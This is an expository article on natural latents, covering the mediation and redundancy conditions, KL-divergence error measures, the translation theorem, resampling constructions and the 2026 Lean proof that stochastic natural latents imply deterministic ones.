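In the 2022 proposal, Wentworth defined natural abstractions by redundancy and then tried to prove that distant parts of a system are independent given them. His later theory makes that independence part of the definition, so it doesn't need the failed factorization theorem.

The later theory is about latent variables. A latent variable, Λ, is an unobserved variable added to a model to explain the observed ones, as a die's bias explains a run of rolls. In December 2022, Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions are minimal latents. A minimal latent makes the observed variables independent of one another while containing as little information about them as possible. For example, two distant chunks of a gas are independent given its temperature and pressure. A record of every molecule between the chunks would also make them independent,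 but it is far from minimal.

*Natural Abstractions* gives a short argument that a minimal latent contains only redundant information. All the variables except X_i can be treated as one big latent. Given this latent, only X_i is still uncertain, so the variables are trivially independent. A minimal latent can't contain anything about the data that the big latent lacks, so dropping any single X_i loses no information about the minimal latent. Chan and colleagues considered the argument informal and wanted a more precise version.

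Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem of May 2023, the exact independence result for T steps of resampling, applies to finite systems, but its latent, X^0, is as large as the system. In December 2023, he and his collaborator David Lorell published the post *Natural Latents*, which gives a definition that handles finite systems without requiring such a large latent.

### Mediation and redundancy

A natural latent Λ satisfies two conditions. Mediation means that the observed variables are independent given Λ. For example, if someone rolls a die of unknown bias 1,000 times, the rolls are independent once the bias is known. Redundancy means that part of the data gives as much information about Λ as all of it. Weak redundancy requires this to hold when any one variable is removed, and strong redundancy requires it to hold for any single variable alone.

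Real systems rarely satisfy either condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average number of extra bits it takes to record outcomes from P using a code designed for Q. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The mediation error is this divergence when P is the true distribution of Λ and the data, and Q is the distribution they would have if the data variables were independent given Λ. With two variables, the error is I(X_1; X_2 | Λ). The redundancy error is the information that the omitted variables would add about Λ.

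For the die, the mediation error is zero. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the redundancy errors are roughly as follows.

| Rolls already seen | Rolls omitted | Information the omitted rolls would add about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 0.004 bits |
| 500 | 500 | 2.5 bits |
| 1 | 999 | 17 bits |

The bias therefore satisfies weak redundancy almost perfectly but falls far short of strong redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell usually group the rolls into two batches of 500 and treat each batch as one variable, which greatly reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Doubling the data adds about half a bit of information about the latent for each independent number in it, and the bias of a six-sided die has five. The error therefore stays near 2.5 bits however large the batches are, although it becomes a smaller share of the total information.

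Unlike the bias, the exact frequencies of the six faces satisfy neither condition. Anyone who knows the exact frequencies and 999 of the rolls can work out the last roll by counting. The rolls are therefore not independent given the frequencies, and 999 rolls don't reveal the frequencies as well as 1,000 do. Wentworth and Lorell warned that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from overlooking details like this.

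### The translation guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, is about what we can learn about one latent from another. Its central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X_1 and X_2, and a second latent Λ′ can be worked out from either variable alone, then Λ determines Λ′.

The proof is short in the exact case. Given any value of Λ, X_1 and X_2 are independent. Since Λ′ is a function of X_1 and a function of X_2, it is then independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

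The approximate version uses conditional entropy, H(Λ′ | Λ), which is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains for someone who knows Λ. For two variables,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X_1) + H(Λ′ | X_2).

In the paper's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The first batch determines that majority exactly, and the flips are independent given the bias. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

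In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell left open whether low conditional entropy means someone could usually guess the right value. It does, because the best guess is wrong with probability at most half the entropy in bits, which is less than 3% in Carol's case.

The theorem applies to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X_1 and X_2 but whose models may otherwise be completely different. Each has a latent that mediates between X_1 and X_2. If Alice's latent is also redundant, it is a function of Bob's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

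Redundancy is also necessary for Alice to get this guarantee. Bob could use X_1 as his latent, since X_1 trivially mediates between X_1 and X_2, or he could use X_2. Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so X_1 and X_2 must each determine it on their own.

The paper applies the same reasoning to scientific theories. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them. Any natural latent in the old theory is then a function of the latents in the new one. Scientists could therefore check whether a concept is likely to survive into the next theory before they know what that theory is.

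The 2022 post had no comparable result. Its guarantees depended on infinite limits, whereas these theorems apply to two finite variables and tolerate small errors in mediation and redundancy. They also don't require a graph of local interactions. However, the agents must agree on how to divide the data into X_1 and X_2, so the problem of choosing variables remains. The paper also assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly and gives no error bound for agents who disagree slightly.

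The theorems also don't show that natural latents exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either variable alone and the two variables are independent given that quantity, which is then a deterministic constraint, as in the Telephone Theorem. Two flips of a coin of unknown bias don't have even a good approximate natural latent, because a single flip gives so little information about the bias. A natural latent can also be as large as the variables themselves, as it is when X_2 is an exact copy of X_1.

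### Resampling every variable once

The 2023 post took natural latents as given and checked that they satisfied the conditions. Wentworth and Lorell returned to resampling to find unknown latents. They conjectured that if a natural latent exists, redrawing all the variables simultaneously would produce one.

In this construction, each new value X′_i comes from the distribution of X_i given the original values of all the other variables. The new values together, X′, are the latent. For example, the data might be three batches of 500 rolls of the same die. Redrawing the first batch means sampling a bias given the other two batches, then rolling 500 times with that bias. The new batch keeps the batches' shared information about the bias, but its individual rolls are new.

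In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell proved a version of the conjecture for three or more variables. If some latent has mediation error ε_med and strong redundancy error ε_red, then the errors of X′ are at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. So if X′ has a large error, no very good natural latent of any kind exists.

They checked the construction on a quantity θ with a standard normal distribution and 24 measurements of it, each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 0.5. They calculated X′ from the distribution of the measurements alone.

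| Latent | Mediation error | Weak redundancy error | Strong redundancy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 0 bits | 0.030 bits | 2.14 bits |
| X′ | 0.001 bits | 0.030 bits | 2.13 bits |

The large strong redundancy error comes from the example, not from the construction. All 24 measurements contain 3.30 bits of information about θ, but one contains only 1.16 bits, so the other 23 add 2.14 bits. Knowing one measurement leaves θ uncertain by about 0.45, compared with 0.10 for all 24. Grouping the measurements into two batches of 12 would reduce the error for θ to 0.49 bits.

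X′ did about as well as θ, which is encouraging, but this was an easy test of the theorem because, with these numbers, the theorem allows X′ an error of up to 15 bits. The result does show that no latent for the 24 separate measurements can both mediate perfectly and have a strong redundancy error below 0.30 bits.

### Latents without added noise

The redundancy condition in the 2023 post and the 2024 construction allows a latent to contain irrelevant randomness. If Alice adds the result of a private coin toss to a natural latent, the new latent still satisfies both mediation and redundancy, but Bob's latent can't determine the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that may include such noise "stochastic". A "deterministic" natural latent must satisfy the stricter condition used in the 2025 paper, that H(Λ | X_i) is close to zero for each variable. In the post introducing the paper, *Natural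 Latents*, they explained that an earlier version had used stochastic latents and needed a confusing caveat throughout.

They conjectured that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one that is nearly as good. One commenter gave the example of a mirror that may be foggy and a person who may have goosebumps, both depending on the temperature. Neither reveals the exact temperature, but if both change at about the same threshold, either one reveals which side of it the temperature is on. The temperature is then a stochastic natural latent, and the side of the threshold is a deterministic one.

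In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. In August they announced their own three-step proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They believed that the deterministic latent's errors would be at most about nine times those of the stochastic one.

1. Redraw the latent using only one of the two variables, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly.
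2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge values of the latent that the chosen variable cannot tell apart. The merging doesn't increase any error, and the variable then determines the latent.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, two other researchers working on natural latents, found that the first step was invalid. Wentworth and Lorell had assumed that redrawing the latent would multiply its errors by at most a fixed factor.

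A fire alarm shows why this is false. Suppose a fire breaks out with probability c, and the alarm sounds in half of all fires and never otherwise. Let Λ be whether the alarm sounds. The only error is the uncertainty about the alarm given whether there is a fire, which averages c bits.

Redrawing Λ using only the fire makes it a fresh coin toss after a fire. The new Λ can then reveal a fire even when the alarm is silent. This has a probability of only c/4, but it is so surprising that it raises the average error to about c(0.25 log₂(1/c) + 0.36) bits. That is five times the original error if c is one in a million and ten times if c is one in a trillion, and the multiple grows without limit as c shrinks. However, this doesn't refute the conjecture, because the alarm itself is a deterministic natural latent.

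In October 2025, Lorell repaired the resampling step by measuring errors with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. If M is the average of P and Q, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½D_KL(P‖M) + ½D_KL(Q‖M).

An outcome adds at most the average of its two probabilities to this total, so very rare events no longer dominate it. Lorell showed that the redrawn latent's errors are at most five times the sum of the original latent's errors. But the rest of the argument used KL divergence, so the conjecture remained open.

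By January 2026, Gillen and Harwood had partial results, including work on variables with only two possible values. Harwood noted that if Λ is any function of X_1 and X_2, then H(Λ | X_1) is at most H(X_2 | X_1), and likewise with the variables swapped. So if the two variables nearly determine each other, every function of them is nearly redundant.

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof of the conjecture, after about a month of work with AI models. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem states that there is a constant C such that, for any two variables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the data satisfies

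I(X_1; X_2 | Γ) + H(Γ | X_1) + H(Γ | X_2) ≤ C × [I(X_1; X_2 | Λ) + I(Λ; X_2 | X_1) + I(Λ; X_1 | X_2)]

for every latent Λ. The left side is the sum of the deterministic errors, and the bracket is the sum of the stochastic ones. This is stronger than the original conjecture in one respect, because the same Γ works for every Λ.

Lorell's first proof gave C = 1,771. Later proofs reduced this to 698 and then to 96, and another result showed C must be at least 1.948. Lorell's experiments suggest the best value is around 2. Another contributor used AI to extend the theorem to any number of variables, with a constant that depends on how many there are.

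The size of C matters because a constant Γ has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X_1; X_2). The theorem improves on this useless latent only if the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/C of the information the variables share. In Carol's example, the two batches share about 3.9 bits and the errors of the bias add up to about one bit. With C = 96, the theorem allows errors of up to 96 bits, so it is uninformative about her coin. It would guarantee a better latent than the constant one if C were 2.

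The theorem also bounds only the total error. One commenter on the proof would prefer to keep the mediation error fixed and bound the redundancy error separately, but the exact version of this is false. The fair coin and the record that is wrong 10% of the time give a counterexample. A stochastic latent that reveals the coin's value 1% of the time, and is otherwise blank, has a mediation error of 0.526 bits and a total redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates at least as well has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals the coin less often.

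### Translation in practice

Even an exact deterministic latent may be hard to translate. Chan and colleagues' example of a one-way permutation applies here. If Bob's latent is Alice's scrambled by such a permutation, both can be natural and each determines the other. Alice can easily compute Bob's latent from hers, but nobody can feasibly compute hers from his.

If the original data are still available, Alice can avoid the problem by recomputing her latent from them. But translation would be most useful when she can't do this, for example when an AI system has observed something that people have not. People would then have to recover their own concepts from the system's latent, and the theorem doesn't provide a practical way to do so.

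Wentworth accepted this objection in 2023 and expected to keep working on it, but the 2025 paper still claims only that translation is possible "in principle". Agents would have to work out for themselves which words refer to which natural latents.
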